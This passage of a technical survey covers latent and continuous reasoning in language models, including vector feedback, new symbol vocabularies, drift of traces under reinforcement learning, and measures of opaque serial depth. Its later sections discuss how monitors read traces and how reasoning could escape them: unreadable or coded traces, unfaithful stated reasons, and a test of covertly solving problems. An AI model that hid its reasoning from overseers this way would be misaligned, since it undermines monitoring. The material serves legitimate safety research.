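This full-bandwidth model used about 1.5 times as much computation in pretraining as a standard model on the same text, so the first two columns do not isolate the effect of feedback. In a cleaner comparison, switching the feedback off in the same trained model lowered its scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points, with the largest drop on MATH-500.

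Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the model did not carry long computations in its vectors. They took four written solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal vectors from the text. They processed all positions in parallel and fed the resulting vectors back in, shifted by one position. Three passes predicted the same next token 99.88% of the time, although three passes can reproduce only two consecutive steps of feedback. This method should have failed if the model had been tracking 400 rearrangements in its vectors alone. Training had also covered only a few steps of feedback at a time.

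### A vocabulary with no prior meaning

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) propose Abstract Chain-of-Thought in *Thinking Without Words*. They add 64 new symbols to a model's vocabulary and let it write up to 128 of them before answering in ordinary text. Each symbol carries six bits, so the longest trace carries 768 bits.

The new symbols start with random embeddings, and training gives them a use in two stages:

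1. In a warm-up, the model first sees a question, a written solution, a series of symbols and the answer. A mask prevents the answer from attending to the written solution, so any information from the solution has to pass through the vectors at the symbols' positions. The model then practises producing symbols from the question alone. The warm-up repeats this sequence three times.
2. Reinforcement learning then rewards symbols and answers that another language model grades highly.

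The table compares this method with similar training on traces in words. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts. Token counts include the answer.

| Model | MATH-500, words → symbols | AlpacaEval, words → symbols | HotpotQA, words → symbols | Tokens on MATH-500, words → symbols |
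|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0 → 94.6 | 65.2 → 65.6 | 60.9 → 62.1 | 1,832 → 167 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.6 → 90.8 | 58.4 → 60.8 | 58.1 → 58.8 | 1,671 → 144 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.2 → 89.8 | 57.1 → 58.7 | 53.4 → 53.8 | 1,523 → 141 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | 73.8 → 74.4 | 32.0 → 33.5 | 42.8 → 42.6 | 1,587 → 153 |

The symbols nearly matched words on harder tests too. Qwen3-8B scored 50.5% with symbols and 51.5% with words on graduate-level science questions, and 24.4% with symbols and 25.6% with words on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. But its AIME responses averaged 3,438 tokens, of which at most 128 could be new symbols. The model may have done much of its reasoning in the other 3,300 or so tokens, which were ordinary text.

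The symbols did more than provide extra positions to compute in. When identical pause tokens replaced them, Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% on MATH-500, below the 82.4% it scored before any of this training. Shuffling the symbols in a finished trace lowered the model's accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order mattered. Performance improved as the vocabulary grew, up to about 64 symbols.

In theory, new symbols are as good as words, because the constructions only require tokens that the next pass can tell apart. For the S5 problem, a vocabulary of 64 symbols is enough to write one symbol per step, since the model needs only 60 if it works out from the question whether the current order is even or odd. Limiting the chain to 128 symbols is a bigger restriction. This fixes the number of passes, which amounts to a fixed number of layers, so the symbols alone cannot take a model beyond TC0 on questions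 of unlimited length. To go beyond TC0, the limit would have to grow with the length of the question.

### Layers of a circuit instead of gates

A token trace can evaluate a circuit one gate at a time, so its length grows with the number of gates. Xu and Sato prove that a trace of vectors can evaluate it one level at a time. Each vector holds the outputs of all the gates at a level, and the next pass uses them to compute the level above. The number of steps then grows only with the circuit's depth, but the model has to be wide enough to hold and process an entire level.

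A vector model can compose 1,000 rearrangements by merging neighbouring pairs, as a parallel circuit does. The first vector holds 500 products of seven bits each, or 3,500 bits. The second holds 250 products, and the tenth holds the answer. A token trace that records every partial product takes 1,000 steps.

Xu and Sato state the general result using the classes TC^*k*, which extend TC0 and TC1 to depth proportional to (log *n*)^*k*. With about (log *n*)^*k* steps, Coconut and looped transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*, while ordinary transformers with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TC^(*k*−1). To prove this limit, they divide the trace into blocks of about log *n* tokens. Each block is short enough for a TC0 circuit to compute, and connecting the circuits for all (log *n*)^(*k*−1) blocks gives a TC^(*k*−1) circuit.

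For *k* = 1, about log *n* vectors are enough to solve the S5 problem, but about log *n* tokens are not if TC^0 differs from NC^1. In general, the result shows a gain only if TC^(*k*−1) differs from TC^*k*. It assumes logarithmic precision, polynomial width, deterministic steps and a separate transformer for each input length. The gain also depends on the problem having a shallow circuit, so vectors are not known to reduce the number of steps needed to evaluate circuits in general.

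Xu and Sato tested the prediction on small models, using looped transformers because they found Coconut harder to train. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements, as in the S5 problem | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding a route in a network of 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
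| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models needed fewer steps, but each loop took more arithmetic because it recomputed every position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is comparable, because much of the processor sits idle fetching stored data when a model writes a token.

### Several routes in one vector

A single vector can hold many possibilities, for example when a model decides whether a route connects two points in a network. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this problem in *D* continuous steps, where *D* is the network's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest route between any two points.

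Let $V_c$ be the set of points reachable from the start in at most *c* links, and let $u_v$ be the embedding of point *v*. The *c*th vector in the trace is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Suppose that links lead from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. The trace starts from the embedding of A. After one step, the vector is an equal mixture of A, B and C, and after two steps it also contains D. Each step works as follows:

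1. The first layer copies the start and end point of every link to a marker for that link.
2. In the second layer, the current vector attends to the markers of links that start at a point in the mixture, and adds their end points.
3. A feed-forward network removes entries below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal.

The model answers by comparing the final vector with two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable, and choosing the one the vector contains.

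The best earlier result with tokens takes about *n*² steps for *n* points. For 1,000 points and a diameter of ten, that is on the order of a million tokens, compared with ten vectors. Zhu and colleagues say they have no matching lower bound for tokens, so the true gap could be smaller. Their model's width also grows in proportion to its vocabulary, which has a token for every point. If an ordinary transformer may have polynomial width, the theorem about TC0 tokens implies that it needs at most *n* tokens, because each pass can find and write one new reachable point. That would reduce the million tokens in this example to 1,000.

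Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer Coconut model on such networks, with the problems phrased as questions about categories. It was almost always right, while a 12-layer model with written traces reached 83%. The Coconut model's vectors resembled the embeddings of reachable points more than those of unreachable ones, as the construction predicts. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model. The weight the model gives to matching links stays bounded during training, so it retains several options at once.

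It is doubtful that larger trained models rely on such a search. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) retrained GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On two logic datasets, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed every vector. One of these datasets was ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to require search. Models trained to answer both immediately and after continuous steps did equally well either way, to within 0.4 points.

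Hao and colleagues' own results suggest the same. On ProsQA, their GPT-2 model scored 77.5% with words and 97.0% with vectors, but it still scored 96.6% when pause tokens replaced the vectors under the same training schedule. The schedule therefore probably explains most of the improvement. The vectors made more difference on GSM8K, where the model scored 24.1% with pause tokens, 34.1% with vectors and 42.9% with words.

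### What sampled tokens add

Sampling tokens gives a model random choices, which Coconut and looped transformers lack during their continuous steps. Xu and Sato prove that this randomness can help with approximate counting, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a formula like "(A and B) or (B and C)". Three assignments satisfy this formula, but adding up the assignments for each part gives four, because the one where A, B and C are all true is counted twice. Larger formulas can have too many overlaps to work out exactly.

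A randomized algorithm can estimate the total from samples. For any ε and δ, its estimate is within a fraction ε of the total with probability at least 1 − δ, and it runs in time polynomial in the formula's length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A model can use its sampled tokens to run this algorithm. It has the same advantage in choosing a random solution, because it can build one piece by piece by estimating how many solutions each choice leaves open.

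The proof assumes that some problems of this kind have efficient randomized algorithms but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is shakier than the belief that TC0 differs from NC1. Many complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can always replace randomized ones with at most a polynomial slowdown. If they are right, the advantage would disappear.

The advantage also does not depend on readable tokens. Renamed tokens allow the same random choices as the originals, as do Ramji and colleagues' new symbols. A full-bandwidth transformer still samples its words, so it can combine random choices with vector feedback.

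### Noise and the cost of training

Writing a token removes errors too small to change which token is chosen, because the next pass starts from that token's exact embedding. A vector passed on directly keeps its errors, which can build up over many steps. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, each of *k* reachable points has a weight of only 1/√*k*, so as the set grows, its weights become harder to distinguish from the small weights that softmax attention gives to irrelevant links. A vector's usable capacity is therefore lower than the number of bits it stores.

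Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in training. A model trained with at most one step of feedback became unstable when the feedback continued longer. Adding a second step in 3% of the training batches kept a model trained on 200 billion tokens stable through 1,000 rounds, but the same schedule failed at 400 billion. Using the second step more often solved the problem. They also added small random errors to the vectors during training to make the model less sensitive to such errors.

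Feedback also slows training. A standard transformer can process a whole training text at once because all the tokens are already known. Each continuous vector depends on the one before it, so Coconut needs *n* + 1 sequential passes for *n* vectors. Wang and colleagues limit training to a few passes over the whole text, but a training step with three passes still takes 1.13 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for one pass.

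Coconut also depended on readable examples. Hao and colleagues first trained it on written solutions and then replaced the written steps with vectors in stages. Without this schedule, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answered immediately.

### Translating vectors back into words

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that people can often recover the reasoning when a model needs its vectors. They used the logit lens to list the ten tokens each vector most favoured, then searched these lists for the steps of a known solution. For a problem in which someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, the lists contained 30, then 40, and finally the total, 70. Depending on the model, they found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered arithmetic problems.

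They also developed a method that does not require a known solution. It proposes a step, changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the vector's favoured tokens change to match. The method confirmed a full line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which limits its use for investigating mistakes. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that continuous vectors contain meaningful steps that researchers can steer.

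Other experiments suggest that the vectors contain little reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped traces between multiple-choice questions. Swapping written traces reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping Coconut vectors left it at about 61%. They conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere.

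These findings are compatible if models use the vectors only on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ProntoQA, one of the two datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models did not need their vectors. A vector can also contain information even if changing it has little effect. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (Huang and Qi, 2026) reports that task information could be identified in continuous vectors, but that changing the vectors affected the following text much less than similar changes during written reasoning.

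Another approach is to train the model to translate its own vectors into readable steps. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* by rewarding a model for both correct answers and translations. The translation reward encourages explanations that match the expected reasoning, but a match does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

All of these translations benefit from training on human solutions, which encourages vectors that match familiar steps. A model that developed its vectors through reinforcement learning alone might use steps that have no short description in words. Ramji and colleagues' symbols raise a similar problem. After reinforcement learning, a few symbols were very common and many were rare, as with words in natural language. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reuses meaningful concepts, but frequencies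 alone do not show what any symbol means.

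## Traces that drift from readable language during training

A trace can lose its ordinary meaning without anyone designing a code or adding new symbols. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so it does not favour readable traces. Training can therefore reinforce an odd use of a word because it helps the model, or only because it happens to appear in successful attempts.

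In theory, this drift does not reduce expressive power as long as the next forward pass can still recover the state. The reward selects for recoverable state, because a model that needs its trace but cannot decode it gets more answers wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens of a trace as carriers of state, as distinct from the "reasoning text", which is what the same tokens mean to someone reading them as English. A right answer after a strange trace does not by itself show whether the tokens carried state in a form the reader does not recognize or the model did not need the trace at all.

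Language mixing is a well-known form of drift. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it human-readable solutions, often mixed languages within a trace. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Someone who reads both languages can follow a mixed trace, so mixing alone hides little. Performance may have dropped because mixing helped the model, or only because the extra reward pulled training away from getting answers right.

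### Right answers after irrelevant traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find routes through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, a task where a program can check every step of a trace. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. Each entry records that the algorithm has discovered a cell or finished with it, along with the cell's distance from the start and an estimate of the distance left. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the traces at random, so that every maze came with the trace of an unrelated one.

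A model trained only to write the route solved 10.0% of mazes without loops. Training on correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training on swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. The researchers then applied a form of reinforcement learning that generates 16 attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives percentages for mazes of the kind each model had trained on.

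| Mazes | Traces in training | Mazes solved, before → after reinforcement learning | Correct solutions with a valid trace, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| Loops allowed | Swapped | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

The swapped traces probably carried no state before reinforcement learning. Any trace in the training data was equally likely to accompany any maze, so a model that put information about the maze into its trace would have matched the data less well. The traces therefore resembled filler and may have helped for the same reasons filler does. This does not conflict with the theorems, because a deep model can search a 900-cell maze without a trace. Joining pairs of short routes into longer ones covers 900 steps in ten rounds.

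Reinforcement learning no longer required the models to imitate unrelated traces, so they could have started storing state in their own traces. The validity check would not reveal this, because it only tests whether the trace is a correct run of A* on the given maze. A better test would be to replace the trace with one from another maze just before the model writes its route.

The models that learned from correct traces on mazes with loops came closest to drift. Rewarding correct routes roughly halved their share of valid traces, while they solved far more mazes. But a single step into a wall makes a whole trace invalid, so the drop may reflect small mistakes that did not affect the route rather than a new meaning for the tokens. On mazes without loops, validity did not fall, so rewarding answers does not always cause drift.

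Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces can improve performance without being interpretable to people. That holds for their mazes, but the content of a trace matters more when a task exceeds the model's depth. In He and colleagues' experiments with rearrangements of five objects, erasing the trace reduced accuracy to chance.

### Recovering from a damaged trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that larger models can often still solve problems after someone alters their traces. They stopped nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, at various points in their traces, changed the text and let each model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most settings, the models still solved nearly all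 the problems in at least five of the eight continuations.

This does not show that the traces were unnecessary, because every change except paraphrasing affected a single step and left the earlier ones in place. A model that has written 400 partial products and finds nonsense where the 401st should be can recompute it from the 400th. The models did have to do extra work. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, their traces were on average 53% to 665% longer than the originals, depending on the model and not counting the inserted text. The test also used only problems that every model had already solved, so it does not measure how well they recover on problems they find hard.

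Paraphrasing the entire trace up to the chosen point lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues' explanation is that the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. After paraphrasing, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to under 8%, and most models finished much sooner. Adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of logic problems solved by three percentage points. Paraphrasing would also lower accuracy if the models kept hidden state in their choice of words, but that probably does not explain the part of the loss that "Wait" recovered, because the added word contains no information about the original wording.

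In another test, one model continued a trace that a different model had begun. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 93.8% of problems when it continued a 32-billion-parameter model's trace and 94.0% when it continued its own. If the larger model had relied on a private code, the smaller one should have solved fewer problems after the switch. However, the switch came only 30% of the way through the trace, so the smaller model may have started the problem again.

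Training a model on paraphrased traces gives a cleaner test, because the model can get used to the new style. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a base model trained on paraphrases of another model's traces did about as well as one trained on the originals. Most of what made those traces useful therefore survived the change of wording.

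### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well a monitor, which is another language model, can work out what Astra did. For example, the monitor may have to determine whether a hint in the question influenced the answer, which steps Astra took in a mathematical problem, or whether its code cheats on a test. At most trace lengths, a monitor given only the trace does worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

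Most of the difference arises because Astra writes shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closes when both models write longer traces of similar length. It does not close in two tests, where a change to the question shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change.

Astra can also do much more without a trace. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the length of competition mathematics problem, in minutes, that models solve half the time when they must answer immediately. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

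These results mainly suggest that Astra needs its traces less, not that it encodes them. But a monitor that reads only the trace will miss the steps Astra now takes within a single forward pass.

Some evidence suggests that the wording drifts too. The institute found that Astra's style is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and contains more unclear phrases. A reader can still generally follow the reasoning, and the institute expects context would explain some but not all of these phrases. Preliminary evidence suggests traces may become harder to read in the later turns of a long task. An unclear phrase may carry state, or it may be a harmless habit. One could test this by rewording such phrases and letting the model continue.

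OpenAI also asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that it normally needs a trace to solve, while it worked on unrelated code. A monitor with access to everything the model wrote always detected this work. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

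Astra has become much better at controlling what its traces look like. In the institute's tests, it followed instructions about the form of its trace in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the traces. Rewarding answers can apparently change how a model uses its trace unintentionally.

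### Counting the steps between interpretable points

How much a model could compute out of a reader's sight depends partly on how long a calculation it can perform between readable tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to measure this. They treat the model's whole computation as a circuit and mark some of its nodes as interpretable, normally the tokens of the question, the trace and the answer. Everything between these nodes is opaque. For a part of the computation that produces a function *f*, the depth is

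$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here *C* is any circuit that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through it. The number of gates in *C* may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table would make every model seem shallow. The model's opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any part between interpretable nodes.

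Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. The researchers therefore count the steps in the circuit that the network already defines, which gives an upper bound:

- An operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, takes one step.
- A function of a single number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also takes one step.
- Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs.
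- Operations that happen in parallel count only once.

The depth of a forward pass grows slowly with the length of the text because longer sums take more steps, while TC0 circuits have constant depth.

The researchers' small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
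| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In the first layer, each unit has only one input, so there is nothing to add. In the second layer and at the output, each unit adds four products, which takes two rounds of pairwise addition. The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same rule works for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. In 52 of these layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and each takes 185 steps. The other ten attend to the whole text and take 199 steps each at the maximum length of 128,000 tokens. Reading in the tokens and scoring the next one add 52 steps, which gives

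$$52 \times 185 + 10 \times 199 + 52 = 11{,}662$$

Doubling the length of the text would add only 20 steps. About three quarters of the steps in a layer come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs, so the total of 11,662 steps does not mean that Gemma can carry out that many steps of reasoning in a single pass.

### When 1,000 tokens stop counting as interpretable

If Gemma writes a trace of 1,000 tokens and training has made all of them unreadable, an opaque path can run through each forward pass, out through the written token and into the next pass, until the model writes its answer. The path covers 1,001 passes, 1,000 for the trace and one for the answer. At a depth of 11,662 per pass, the total is about 11.7 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the same kind of multiplication for models that pass on vectors instead of words.

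Readable tokens between the unreadable ones do little to interrupt such a path, because later passes can attend directly to any earlier token. If 100 of the 1,000 tokens are unreadable, a path can skip the other 900 and still run through 101 passes, or about 1.2 million steps. A few unreadable phrases in an otherwise readable trace can therefore raise the bound considerably.

The bound does not account for how much less information a token holds than a vector, so it is the same for a chain of 1,000 unreadable tokens as for a chain of 1,000 vectors.

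The score depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to whoever calculates it. They suggest checking whether a reader can use the trace to answer questions about the model's reasoning, as in OpenAI's monitoring tests. Astra shows a problem with this approach, because an empty trace lowers a monitor's score even though it contains no unreadable tokens.

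The researchers also suggest considering how the model learned to write its trace. Imitating human text gives tokens their ordinary meanings, while rewarding answers separately trains the model to make those tokens useful. They think pretraining still shapes the traces of current reasoning models more than reinforcement learning does, so the traces are probably interpretable, but much more reinforcement learning could change that.

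### Counting tokens by their origin

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, designed their version of the measure to avoid judging legibility. A token counts as interpretable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating text, code or other material that people can understand. Their definition also bars developers from adding outputs without such an origin, training the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data, or adjusting its weights by passing gradients back through the tokens.

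Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions even if it garbles the trace. A garbled trace of 1,000 tokens therefore gets the same score as a readable one, which is the depth of a single forward pass.

The researchers chose this rule so that a company could calculate the score before training, from the model's design and the training plan. Nobody can predict at that stage how legible the traces will be, and legibility is harder to define and measure. The researchers also suspect that developers will find it easier to keep traces readable if their models have low opaque serial depth.

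For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* entries and a text of *S* tokens, the score is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

If every layer of Gemma 3 27B attended to the whole text, this would give 62 × 86 = 5,332, less than half of DeepMind's figure. The result is lower mainly because a gate in Redwood's version can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one step can combine several operations. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

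No open-weight model that reasons in words scores above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model scored more than twice that. They found that the depth of open models had grown slowly, because developers have relied on longer traces for longer computations.

Astra's design is not public, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra, and that greater depth may have contributed to the fall in monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its traces. That statement does not cover Astra's shorter traces or its greater ability to answer without a trace.

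The two versions treat encoded traces differently. The table shows the longest opaque path, in forward passes, for a trace of 1,000 tokens.

| Trace | DeepMind's version | Redwood's version |
|---|---|---|
| Readable language | 1 | 1 |
| Language garbled by reinforcement learning | Up to 1,001 | 1 |
| Ordinary-looking text with a code that emerged from reinforcement learning | 1, or up to 1,001 if a test exposes the code | 1 |
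| New symbols with no prior meaning | Probably 1,001 | 1,001 |

Garbled words and new symbols may work in the same way, since reinforcement learning determined how the model uses both. Redwood's version distinguishes them by their history. A low score on Redwood's version means any long computation has to pass through written tokens, where someone can at least look for it, but the tokens may still be unreadable. DeepMind's version can reflect the loss of meaning, but only after someone has established by other means that the trace is unreadable. Neither score can reveal a code, and a model may use only a small part of the depth either score allows.

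### Requiring the trace to stay legible

Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the trace to look like fairly legible, grammatical language, so that garbling would raise the score. They weakly oppose this because it would encourage companies to train traces to look like clean English. A little such training might prevent drift that results from chance or weak pressure, but it could also produce traces that read well and misrepresent the model's reasoning. The requirement would also miss any state that ordinary-looking text encodes in its word choice.

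A stricter rule would require the model to perform equally well when a program rewords its trace every few steps, which is too often for much hidden work to build up between rewordings. No company could know before training whether its model would pass. A model could also pass by using a code that gives whole statements a second meaning, such as using "good" to mean "bad", although the researchers think a model is unlikely to develop an elaborate code of this kind.
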